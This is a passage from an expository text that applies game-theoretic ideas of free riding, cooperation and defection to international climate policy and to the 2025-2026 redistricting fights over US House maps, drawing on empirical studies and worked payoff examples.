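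The two-country example shows why. Without a treaty, each country makes cuts of 10, because its own citizens gain enough to justify them. If the second country stops cutting, the first raises its cuts to 12, because each cut now prevents worse damage. If the second country raises its cuts to 15 instead, the first drops to 9. Economists call such efforts *strategic substitutes*, meaning that more effort by one country gives the other less reason to act. In the linear public goods game, members don't react to each other this way, because each gains 8 by keeping the tokens whatever the others do.

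A government that free rides should ignore what other countries do or move in the opposite direction. The collective-action model predicts reciprocity only if we add something, such as repeated play in which each country threatens to stop cooperating if the others stop. Kennard and Schnakenberg conclude that Aklin and Mildenberger's tests provide no evidence about how well the model explains climate politics. Some versions of the model would predict Europe's persistence after 2001. Domestic conflict doesn't rule out free riding either. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) cites Kennard and Schnakenberg and notes that people inside a country can disagree about climate policy while the country still free rides on others.

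This objection is right about the models, so Aklin and Mildenberger haven't refuted the claim that each country does too little because most of the benefit goes abroad. They still have a good case against a narrower idea, common in talk about defection, that governments cut emissions only as long as others do.

Aklin and Mildenberger defended their position in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The complaint in that title is hard to dismiss, whatever one makes of the earlier tests. If the free-riding theory is compatible with countries acting, failing to act, and continuing to act after a large country leaves, none of those facts can count as evidence for it. Its supporters need a prediction that could turn out to be false.

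### Population and carbon prices

The free-riding model makes one specific prediction, that larger countries should do more because they keep more of the benefit of their own cuts at home. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) derived and tested this prediction in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*.

In the model, each person in country i gets b(A) − c(a_i), where A is the total of all countries' cuts and a_i is the cut per person in country i. If the country has P_i people and each cuts one unit more, the total rises by P_i. Each citizen then gains P_i × b′(A), where b′(A) is the benefit to one person of one more unit, and pays c′(a_i), the cost of the extra unit. A government that cares only about its own citizens stops where the two are equal. It can get people to cut by that amount with a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of emissions, of

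carbon price in country i = P_i × b′(A)

There is only one atmosphere, so b′(A) is the same everywhere, and the ratio of two countries' carbon prices should equal the ratio of their populations. The details of the benefits and costs don't affect this ratio. Letting countries form a coalition makes the prediction stronger, since at most two join and the largest country is always one of them. If governments cared equally about everyone in the world, they would all set the same price, whatever their populations.

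The United States has about 33 times as many people as Sweden and 2.6 times as many as Japan so, other things being equal, its carbon price should have been higher than theirs by the same multiples. In 2020, the emissions-weighted average price was about $0.73 a tonne in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden.

Three countries are too few to prove much, so Schmidt and colleagues compared 195. They found no significant relationship between population and carbon prices. The result was the same when they left out China and India, when they looked only at Europe, and when they looked only at the 40 countries that had a carbon price. Among those 40, they still found no relationship after allowing for income, emissions per person, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels, industry, air pollution and expected climate damage.

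This is some evidence against the free-riding account, but a carbon price is only part of a country's climate policy. The United States has relied more on subsidies and on rules for cars and power stations, which the measure leaves out. EU members also share a carbon market, so a bloc with more people than the United States partly sets their prices. And 40 countries is a small sample for separating the effect of size from other influences.

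Houskeeper (2024), in *Three Essays on the International Politics of Climate Change*, used a different measure and got a different result. He estimated what each country's emissions would have been without climate policy and compared that with its actual emissions. Size strongly predicted the difference when combined with a country's costs and benefits. Combining them is arguably closer to the theory, because a large country with nothing to gain from a stable climate has no reason to do more than a small one. Houskeeper also compared countries that signed climate treaties with similar ones that didn't, and found no evidence that the treaties had succeeded. Aklin and Mildenberger could take that as a sign that treaties matter less than domestic politics. Houskeeper blames the treaties' design, which relies on many countries collectively rewarding and punishing one another.

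People who work on climate policy seem to side with Aklin and Mildenberger. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate negotiations and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, on the whole saw opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle. The experts rated free riding as very important less often than most of the other obstacles.

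### Following other countries

Kennard and Schnakenberg's version of free riding does predict that if countries' efforts are substitutes, each will do less when the others do more. Melnick tested this using climate laws in 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024, along with two indexes of how strict countries' policies were, and found the opposite. When policies elsewhere were on average one point stricter, a country's own policies were about 0.85 points stricter the next year, even after allowing for each country's steady trend.

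Something else could be pushing all countries in the same direction, such as a fall in the price of solar panels, and Melnick treats the results as correlations only. American presidential elections provide a somewhat better test, because they suddenly change what other countries can expect from a large emitter. If efforts were substitutes, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. After Trump's victory the number fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. After Biden's, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, against an average of 11.6 per cent. (That estimate draws on about four years either side of the election, which leaves plenty of room for other causes.)

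Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. Nobody knows how well a green economy will pay, so an ambitious policy in one country is a sign that its government is optimistic. In the two-country example, if the first country raises its cuts from 10 to 15, that alone makes the second lower its cuts from 10 to 9. But if the second country also concludes from the increase that the earliest cuts are worth 70 instead of 60, it will raise its cuts to 11. At a value of 65, the two effects cancel out and the second country stays at 10.

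In Melnick's model, governments are always tempted to free ride, but learning outweighs that temptation when a government's optimism is large compared with the risk of an expensive policy that may fail. Some countries will therefore follow a leader while others free ride. Consistent with this, Melnick finds stricter policies in countries where citizens give climate change higher priority.

Under this theory, a government that follows another isn't rewarding it for cooperating, and a government that holds back may be pessimistic rather than selfish. Evidence that wind farms make money could change a pessimistic government's mind, but a threat of tariffs wouldn't provide any such evidence.

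### Winners and losers at home

Treating a country as a single player also hides who loses from its climate policy. In the two-country example, a treaty raises each country's payoff from 800 to 900. Suppose in each country the owners of oil and coal lose 150 from the treaty and everyone else gains 250. The country as a whole is in a prisoner's dilemma, but the owners would rather have no treaty even if the other country complied. If they control the government, the country is in deadlock.

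In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) put such conflicts at the centre of climate politics. They distinguish assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and beef farms, from assets that climate change threatens, such as fisheries and coastal houses. The first kind loses value if climate policy succeeds, and the second if it fails. Some owners could lose everything, and they will fight harder than people who only expect to pay slightly more tax.

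Their example of a whole country in this position is Saudi Arabia, which worked to undermine the IPCC's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would have welcomed other countries cutting their emissions in response to the report. Saudi Arabia behaved like an opponent instead, because any country's cuts would reduce the value of its oil.

Opponents of a climate treaty also live in countries that would gain from it overall. Power plants in Bełchatów, Poland, produce a fifth of the country's electricity. The company that runs them and the coal mine employs 8,000 people in a city of 60,000, and nearly everyone else depends on it indirectly. To people there, a climate treaty may look more like a plan to close their city than a shared bargain. Larger opponents have more money to spend. According to Colgan, Green and Hale, the five largest private oil companies spend over $200 million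 a year on climate lobbying.

These positions can change, because each policy alters what people own and how much power their assets give them. Carmakers long resisted climate policy, but some now hope to profit from electric vehicles and support rules they used to oppose. A payoff table drawn up in 2005 may have misclassified them by 2020. Compensation can also change people's positions, as it did for the losing members of the public goods game. Colgan, Green and Hale think researchers have given too little attention to compensating the losers within countries. They mention that Britain's Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, an example that also shows that the people who can block a change aren't always the ones who deserve compensation.

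Some writers combine the two theories. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published by the British Academy, describes how fossil fuel producers pass the costs of change on to consumers or lobby to prevent change. It says this makes climate change a global problem dominated by a "defection outcome". That label describes emissions reasonably well, but it is misleading about how they came about. If producers blocked a law that most voters wanted, the voters didn't defect from anything, and the producers never wanted the joint outcome.

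The diagnosis also affects the remedy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that trade sanctions may work best if countries are free riding, but that a carbon charge on imports may be enough to reassure governments that mainly fear losing industries to countries with laxer rules. Such a charge does very little to remedy free riding. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) calculate in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* that even the best-designed carbon border taxes, added to existing tariffs, would deliver only 3.4 per cent of what a global solution could.

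*Heterogeneity and global climate action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) models how differences between countries affect total climate action. Each country repeatedly decides whether to act. High emissions are a reason to act, and other countries' actions create peer pressure. The decision also depends on the country's own leanings, which reflect things like income, vulnerability to climate damage and revenue from fossil fuels.

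Suppose strong peer pressure gets reluctant countries to act. As emissions fall, acting seems less urgent and the most reluctant countries stop. Peer pressure drops at once, but emissions take time to rise again, so nothing holds back the next most reluctant countries. They stop too, and peer pressure may eventually favour doing nothing. Galanis and colleagues fitted the model to countries' records of passing climate laws and ran it forward to 2050. Under current conditions, action stopped growing before the world reached net zero, the point at which it adds no more greenhouse gases than it removes. In the model, the world reached net zero only when peer pressure was strong and countries had fairly similar preferences.

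The model still treats each country as one actor with a yes-or-no choice, so it can't show who within a country changes their mind. But it suggests that governments can stop acting for different reasons. The first countries to drop out had little wish to act, while later ones may have been willing to continue if more of the others had.

### After the second American withdrawal

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement for a second time, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. No other government withdrew in 2025. That September China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, a reduction of 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. In November the EU's environment ministers backed a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2040, though they allowed up to 5 percentage points of the cut to come from credits bought abroad.

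This response doesn't fit the idea that one large defection makes cooperation unravel. It fits Aklin and Mildenberger's theory better, because they expect governments to carry on unless their own domestic politics change. The EU's target came out of a domestic argument in which countries worried about their industries won concessions.

But the same events are only weak evidence against the version of free riding that Kennard and Schnakenberg defend. If the two-country example had eight identical countries instead, each would make cuts of 5. If one left, the other seven would each raise their cuts to about 5.5. That increase would be very hard to detect among everything else that affects a government's target. Melnick's theory is no easier to test this way, because the withdrawal should make other governments more pessimistic about green policy, but cheap solar panels and batteries could make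 them more optimistic at the same time.

Governments had also been preparing their 2035 targets long before the withdrawal, and setting a target doesn't in itself reduce emissions. The Paris Agreement seems to have helped make national targets normal. Climate Policy's *National Action on Climate Change Now Covers 89% of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* reports that national action spread rapidly around the time of landmark agreements. After Paris, national targets covered 89 per cent of the world's emissions, or 76 per cent excluding the United States. The timing suggests that treaties matter more than Aklin and Mildenberger allow, although governments may also sign treaties when they are already planning to act.

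Whether the United States "defected" depends on whose preferences we count. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was a con job. If he meant it, his administration wanted no agreement and was not hoping to benefit from one. The administrations that joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 and rejoined it in 2021 apparently did want an agreement, and millions of Americans still do. Other countries can fairly complain that American promises last only until the next election.

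### Emissions and the politics behind them

The labels fit best when we apply them to emissions themselves. Suppose the country in the earlier example, which suffers 2 per cent of the $200 of harm from each tonne, earns $30 by emitting one tonne more than it agreed to while everyone else keeps to their targets. It bears $4 of the harm, so it is $26 better off, while the rest of the world loses $196. Under Turner's definition, this is a defection unless a dollar counts more than 7.5 times as much for the emitter as for everyone else. A very poor country might meet that test, but a rich one could hardly claim to. The harm to others is also the same whether or not the emitting government believes in it.

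Labeling a country a cooperator or a defector requires an agreed target, and governments still disagree about whether to divide emissions cuts by wealth, population or past emissions. They also disagree about how much rich countries should pay others to comply, a question countries also had to settle for the Montreal Protocol.

The labels don't carry over to the people who decide how much a country emits. A miner in Bełchatów who votes against closing the mine expects to be worse off even if every country keeps its promises, and may well be right. The miner isn't trying to benefit from other miners' sacrifices. Threatening Poland with tariffs for defecting would give that miner no reason to vote differently, whereas a believable offer of another job might.

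## Applying the checks to electoral maps in the United States

In the fight over American electoral maps, both parties claim to want fair elections, and each accuses the other of breaking the rules. This differs from the case of a miner who votes to keep a coal mine open, because the miner never wanted the climate treaty.

The US House of Representatives has 435 members, each elected from one district. In most states the legislature draws the districts, so the party that controls it can gain an advantage by packing the other side's voters into a few districts or spreading them thinly over many. Americans call this *gerrymandering*. States normally redraw their maps once a decade, after the census. Between 1970 and 2025, only two states chose to redraw theirs at any other time, according to Ballotpedia's *Redistricting ahead of the 2026 elections*.

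### Texas, California and the states that followed

In July 2025 President Trump urged Texas to redraw its map. His party had a slim House majority and faced a difficult midterm election. He told reporters that "just a very simple redrawing" would gain five seats, as Cameron recounts in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026). Texas adopted a new map in August, and Missouri and North Carolina followed with maps aimed at one Democratic seat each.

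California's Democrats answered with Proposition 50, a map aimed at five Republican seats. Voters approved it in November 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had presented it as an essential tool for fighting back, according to OPB's *California voters approve new US House map to boost Democrats in 2026* (2025).

Courts changed the contest several times. In November 2025, federal judges voted two to one to block the Texas map, finding that it probably discriminated against minority voters. The Supreme Court overturned that finding in December and let Texas use the map. A judge in Utah threw out a Republican map under the state's law against gerrymandering and imposed one with a Democratic seat. Then in April 2026 the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had protected many majority-Black districts. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for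 Democrats to win* (2026) describes how Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee then targeted districts where Black voters had been electing their preferred candidates.

| | Seats the new map targeted | Targeted seats won |
|---|---|---|
| **Republican gains** | | |
| Texas | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | 4 | 1 at most |
| Ohio | 2 | 0 |
| Missouri | 1 | 0 (courts blocked the map) |
| North Carolina | 1 | 0 |
| Alabama | 1 | 0 |
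| Tennessee | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | 1 | Probably 1, after a run-off |
| **Democratic gains** | | |
| California | 5 | 5 |
| Utah | 1 | 1 |

(The results come mainly from the list in Oppenheim's *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026). Ohio's constitution required a new map anyway, so it is a less clear case than Texas.)

Republicans also gave other reasons for their maps. Cameron quotes the Florida party's chairman, who cited population changes since 2020 and a census that had undercounted the state. Democrats mostly justified theirs as retaliation, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised "maximum warfare, everywhere, all the time". The Texas Tribune reports that by spring 2026, Republicans who had defended redrawing maps mid-decade were complaining that it was unfair when Democrats did it.

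In November 2026 Democrats won at least 257 seats and took control of the House. Whether the Republican maps backfired depends on what the results are compared with. Bisognano, who runs the Democrats' redistricting campaign, compares them with the seats Republicans already held and counts a net loss of 11 in the states Republicans targeted (*Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme*, 2026). But Republicans would have lost many seats that year under any map. Rakich estimates that they won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps (*Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, 2026).

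*Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* (Trende, 2026) makes such a comparison for North Carolina, where Republicans lost at least six of their own seats. The typical district there swung about 17.4 points towards the Democrats compared with the 2024 presidential vote. Applying that swing to the old districts gives Democrats ten of the fourteen seats, the same number they appeared to have won under the new map. The method is rough, since candidates might have campaigned differently in the old districts, but it is a better guide to a map's effect than a count of gains and losses.

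### Counting the seats

Suppose two states have 10 seats each. Party A draws the map in one and party B draws it in the other. A fair map splits a state 5–5, and a partisan map gives the party that draws it 7 of the 10 seats. If both parties care only about their total seats, the payoffs are as follows, with party A's first.

| | B draws a fair map | B draws a partisan map |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws a fair map** | 10, 10 | 8, 12 |
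| **A draws a partisan map** | 12, 8 | 10, 10 |

Each party does better with a partisan map whatever the other does. But two partisan maps give the parties the same result as two fair maps, so the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) equals the payoff for mutual defection (P), and this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The parties are dividing a fixed 20 seats, so neither can defect in Turner's sense if their seats count equally. The same is true if the parties are competing for control of the House, because only one can have it.

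Now suppose that any partisan map also harms each party as much as losing one seat would, and that a second partisan map adds no further harm.

| | B draws a fair map | B draws a partisan map |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws a fair map** | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| **A draws a partisan map** | 11, 7 | 9, 9 |

With payoffs of 11, 10, 9 and 7, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one as long as the common loss is worth less than two seats. If the loss is worth more than two seats, the game becomes a stag hunt, because neither party would want to draw a partisan map first but each would still respond to one with its own.

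Calling either party a defector in a prisoner's dilemma requires evidence that both see a common loss and count it as their own. One plausible loss is money. Political Wire's *Redistricting War Cools After Midterms* (2026) quotes a report that Republicans spent tens of millions of dollars to flip just a few seats, and that neither party had much appetite for more. Another is that new maps give sitting members voters who don't know them. In one Texas district, about three in five voting-age residents were new to the Republican incumbent, who lost, though Trende thinks she would probably have lost anyway. Damage to democracy belongs in the payoff table only if the politicians who draw the maps care about it or expect voters to punish them for it.

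The second table also affects how we label retaliation. If A draws a partisan map while B's is fair, A gains 1 and B loses 3, so under equal weights A has defected. If B then retaliates, B gains 2 and A loses 2. The total stays at 18, so B hasn't defected. But if each party loses another seat because of the second partisan map, both end up with 8. B then gains only 1 by retaliating and A loses 3, so retaliating is a defection too. Whether Proposition 50 was a defection therefore depends partly on whether a second gerrymander does further damage or only cancels the first one's advantage. It also depends on whether we take the fair maps or the Texas map as the baseline.

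### When one party draws more of the maps

The two parties in the example each draw one map, but real parties don't have equal opportunities. Before the 2026 elections, 44 per cent of House districts were in states whose maps favoured Republicans, and 26 per cent in states whose maps favoured Democrats, according to Wolf (2026), in *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*. (Wolf wants Democrats to redraw more maps.)

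Suppose party A draws the maps in two states and party B in only one, and each state has 10 seats. Each partisan map still moves two seats to the party that drew it, and any gerrymandering still harms each party as much as losing one seat would.

| | B draws a fair map | B draws a partisan map |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws fair maps** | 15, 15 | 12, 16 |
| **A draws partisan maps** | 18, 10 | 16, 12 |

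B is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would rather have fair maps everywhere than partisan maps everywhere. A is in deadlock, because it gets 16 when everyone gerrymanders and only 15 when nobody does. B can sincerely accuse A of defecting from an arrangement that would help everyone, but that arrangement would leave A worse off. A would prefer fair maps everywhere only if it believed partisan maps caused a common loss worth more than two seats.

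Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021) make a similar argument in *Democracy by Deterrence*. They argue that parties sometimes pass up legal ways to tilt elections because they fear retaliation. The law limits how far each party can go, and those limits determine what happens if restraint breaks down. When the limits are similar, each party can threaten about as much harm as it could suffer, and restraint can last. When one party can go much further than the other, it has less to fear, and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

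In the example with one state each, permanent retaliation sustains fair maps if both parties give the next round at least half the weight of the present one, since (11 − 10)/(11 − 9) = 1/2. With two states against one, retaliation fails however much weight Party A gives to later rounds. If Party A abandons fair maps, it gets 18 in the first round and 16 in every later one, compared with 15 per round under fair maps.

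A law can limit the parties unequally without mentioning either one. Helmke and colleagues point out that American law bars legislators from writing statutes that target people for their party affiliation, but lets them draw districts that weaken the collective influence of city voters. This mattered less when each party had supporters of every kind. Now that city voters and racial minorities lean heavily towards the Democrats, the same rules give Republicans more room to manipulate elections and leave them less exposed to retaliation. Helmke and colleagues support this with data on the states but don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

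The events of 2025 fit the model fairly well. Jeffries said that in July he had warned the Republican Speaker of the House that the Texas plan was treacherous, but Texas went ahead. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that more Republican than Democratic states could easily redraw their maps. California's leaders could respond only by asking voters to set aside an independent commission's map. In April 2026, Virginia's Democrats also won a referendum on a new map, but the effort failed before the election.

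The 2026 elections made the two parties' opportunities to redraw maps more equal. By Wolf's count, Republicans lost the power to pass new maps in seven states and Democrats gained it in five. Before the 2028 elections, Republicans could redraw maps in up to 10 states and Democrats in up to 12, though Democrats often face more legal hurdles. If Helmke and colleagues are right, restraint should now be easier to sustain. Many Democrats told reporters that they would stop redrawing maps if Republicans stopped, and Political Wire's *Where the Redistricting Wars Are Probably Headed* (2026) quotes a report that they hoped to use their new leverage to reach a truce.

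However, a truce wouldn't prove the model right. Republicans may hold back because their maps won so few seats, and some Democratic governors may do so because they have national ambitions and don't want to look too partisan. The Democrats' offer may be sincere, but it also serves their interests. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), estimates that if every state had used a party-blind map, Democrats might have won close to two-thirds of the House. A party that expects to gain that much from fair maps could support them without seeing any common loss.

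The model also treats each party as a single player. In December 2025, Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate rejected a map designed to favour Republicans in all nine of the state's districts, although Trump wanted it. Indiana's Democrats had no map to retaliate with. A state legislator bears much of the local anger over a new map, while Republicans across the country share the benefit. This resembles the game between two groups of three, in which each contribution helped the contributor's own team and hurt the other. Trump could call the senators' vote defection from the party, and Democrats could praise it as cooperation.

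### When both parties protect their incumbents

A truce between the parties can hurt voters if the parties agree to make each other's seats safe. Suppose each party in the two-state example still wins 10 seats, but the parties redraw the districts so that no incumbent is likely to lose. If each party values that safety at 1 point, each party's score rises from 10 to 11. If voters lose the equivalent of 4 points because they can no longer remove a bad representative, the combined total for parties and voters falls by 2.

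If only the parties count, this agreement is cooperation, and a legislator who leaks the plan to the newspapers is a defector. Counting voters as well makes the agreement more like the lysine cartel. California had a map of this kind after 2001, and none of the 153 congressional and state legislative seats up for election in 2004 changed parties. California's voters later gave the job of drawing maps to the independent commission whose map Proposition 50 set aside.

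Such a deal can be hard to tell from an honourable compromise. Ohio's commission agreed on its 2025 map with support from both parties. Bisognano describes it as a compromise that spared Democrats a much worse map, while Cameron reports that Republicans advertised it as giving them an edge in 12 of the state's 15 districts instead of 10. Both accounts could be true if the alternative was a map that gave Republicans an edge in 13. An analyst would need to ask what the voters in those districts gained or lost, as well as whether both parties supported the map.

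Partisan maps can also reduce competition. The statistician Kosuke Imai told Cameron before the election that gerrymandering does this even when the party that drew the maps is unpopular enough to lose seats.

### Rival ideas of a fair map

In the examples so far, a 5–5 split counted as fair, which is easy to accept when both parties have equal support. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of a state's voters support party A and 40 per cent support party B. Several reasonable standards of fairness can then lead to quite different maps of the state's 10 districts.

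- **Proportionality.** The parties should win seats in line with their votes, so A should get 6 and B should get 4.
- **Compactness.** Districts should have simple shapes and keep towns together. If the parties' supporters are evenly mixed across the state, every compact district will have a 60–40 majority for A, which will win all 10.
- **Competition.** Both parties should have a real chance in as many districts as possible. At most eight districts can be split 50–50, with the remaining two made up entirely of A's supporters. A small swing could then give A anything from 2 seats to 10.
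- **Minority representation.** Racial minorities should have a fair chance to elect candidates of their choice. This may mean drawing a long district to join communities that live far apart.

Compactness and proportionality can conflict in real states. In *Locating the Representational Baseline*, Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2019) studied Massachusetts, where Republicans regularly win over 30 per cent of the vote but no House seats. Using voting patterns from some past elections, they found that Republican voters were spread so evenly that no map could have given the party even one of the state's nine districts. A critic who looked only at the seats might accuse Democrats of gerrymandering, even though where voters lived was enough to produce the result.

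In Utah, the court's map put much of Salt Lake City into one Democratic district, which gave the state's Democratic minority a reliable seat but also left three very safe Republican districts. The old map had divided the city, and Trende suggests that three Republicans could have lost under it with the 2026 swing. Judged by proportionality, the new map was fairer in a normal year, but it probably saved some Republicans their seats in 2026.

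The *Callais* case concerned minority representation in Louisiana's congressional map. About a third of the state's residents are Black, and two of its six districts had Black majorities. Supporters saw that as fair representation, but the Supreme Court ruled that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. A legislator who voted for it could claim to have complied with the Voting Rights Act and still be accused of violating the Constitution.

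These standards are rival agreements, like the three rules for paying for the flood wall, but some participants may prefer the current map to one or more of the standards.

Another, simpler baseline is that states shouldn't redraw their maps between censuses unless a court orders it. By that standard, Texas broke the arrangement first in 2025, and California followed. But the map Texas replaced was also a gerrymander, as were maps in some Democratic states. A truce that freezes today's maps would favour whichever party has already gerrymandered more. Some Democrats therefore feel strongly that they should redraw Wisconsin's map before any truce, which Republicans could reasonably see as breaking the truce before it starts.

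### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

A simple rule can have an advantage even if it isn't the fairest one. The political scientist Barry Weingast gives a reason in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can violate the rights of one of two groups of citizens and get away with it unless both groups resist.

For example, suppose each group starts with 8 points. A violation takes 3 from its victim, and each group that resists loses 1. If the ruler targets group A and both groups resist, the violation fails and each ends up with 7. If A resists alone, it ends up with 4, while B keeps its 8. In a single round, B is always better off not resisting. A knows this and doesn't resist either, so the ruler succeeds.

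The groups can do better if the game is repeated. If the ruler expects both groups to resist any violation, it has no reason to attempt one, and each group keeps 8. Suppose B once fails to help A and the groups never cooperate again. B saves 1 now, but if the ruler then picks a victim at random in each round, B loses 1.5 per round on average. Helping A is worthwhile if B gives the next round at least 0.4 times the weight of the present one. If B expects to be the victim only one time in ten, the required weight rises to about 0.77. If B never expects to be the victim, helping A is not worthwhile, however much weight B gives to later rounds.

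Both groups must also recognise the same acts as violations. If A sees a violation and B does not, A resists alone and loses. Weingast argues that citizens rarely solve this problem on their own, because their interests and values differ. A constitution or a pact between elites can help by setting limits that everyone can see. His main historical example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which former opponents agreed on what a king could not do.

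In redistricting, the party that draws the map acts as the ruler, and voters on both sides would have to resist together. They are unlikely to unite against a map because it fails a test of proportionality, since the tests conflict and most people can't apply them. The rule "no new maps until the next census" is much easier to check. Missouri's voters, who usually elect Republicans, firmly rejected their legislature's new map in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026). This is the kind of resistance Weingast describes, although some of those voters may simply have been angry with Trump.

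By contrast, more than 64 per cent of California's voters had approved Proposition 50 a year earlier, according to Bisognano. Many may have seen it as a justified response to a violation in Texas, whereas a Texas Republican could see two parties engaged in ordinary politics.

### Whether voters excuse their own side

Voters may also recognise a breach and forgive it. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) asked Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. Some candidates held undemocratic positions, such as supporting a redistricting plan that would give their party extra seats despite a fall in the polls. These candidates lost only around a tenth of their votes as a result, and strong partisans were less willing than others to punish them. The experiment shows that many voters put party or policy first, but it does not show that they do so because they expect the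 other side to cheat.

Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. In a survey of nearly 2,000 Americans, partisans were more willing to break democratic norms if they believed the other party's supporters would do the same. That link could have been a coincidence, or partisans might have been making excuses for what they already wanted to do. So in two experiments with about 4,400 people in total, the researchers told some participants that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had thought. Those participants became more committed to the norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

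So at least some voters break norms because they expect their opponents to do so first. They resemble the superpowers in Plous's perceptual dilemma, who armed because each misjudged the other. In a larger test with over 32,000 participants, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) compared 25 ways of improving Americans' political attitudes. Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents was again among the more effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

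These studies measured what people said in surveys, usually soon after they had read the correction, and attitudes may change back once a campaign starts. The remedy also works only if voters' fears are exaggerated. In 2025, California Democrats who feared that Texas Republicans would redraw Texas's map were right, as were Texas Republicans who expected California to retaliate. Researchers could still truthfully tell them what the other party's voters think of gerrymandering, but that would do little to reassure them while the politicians those voters elect keep drawing the maps.
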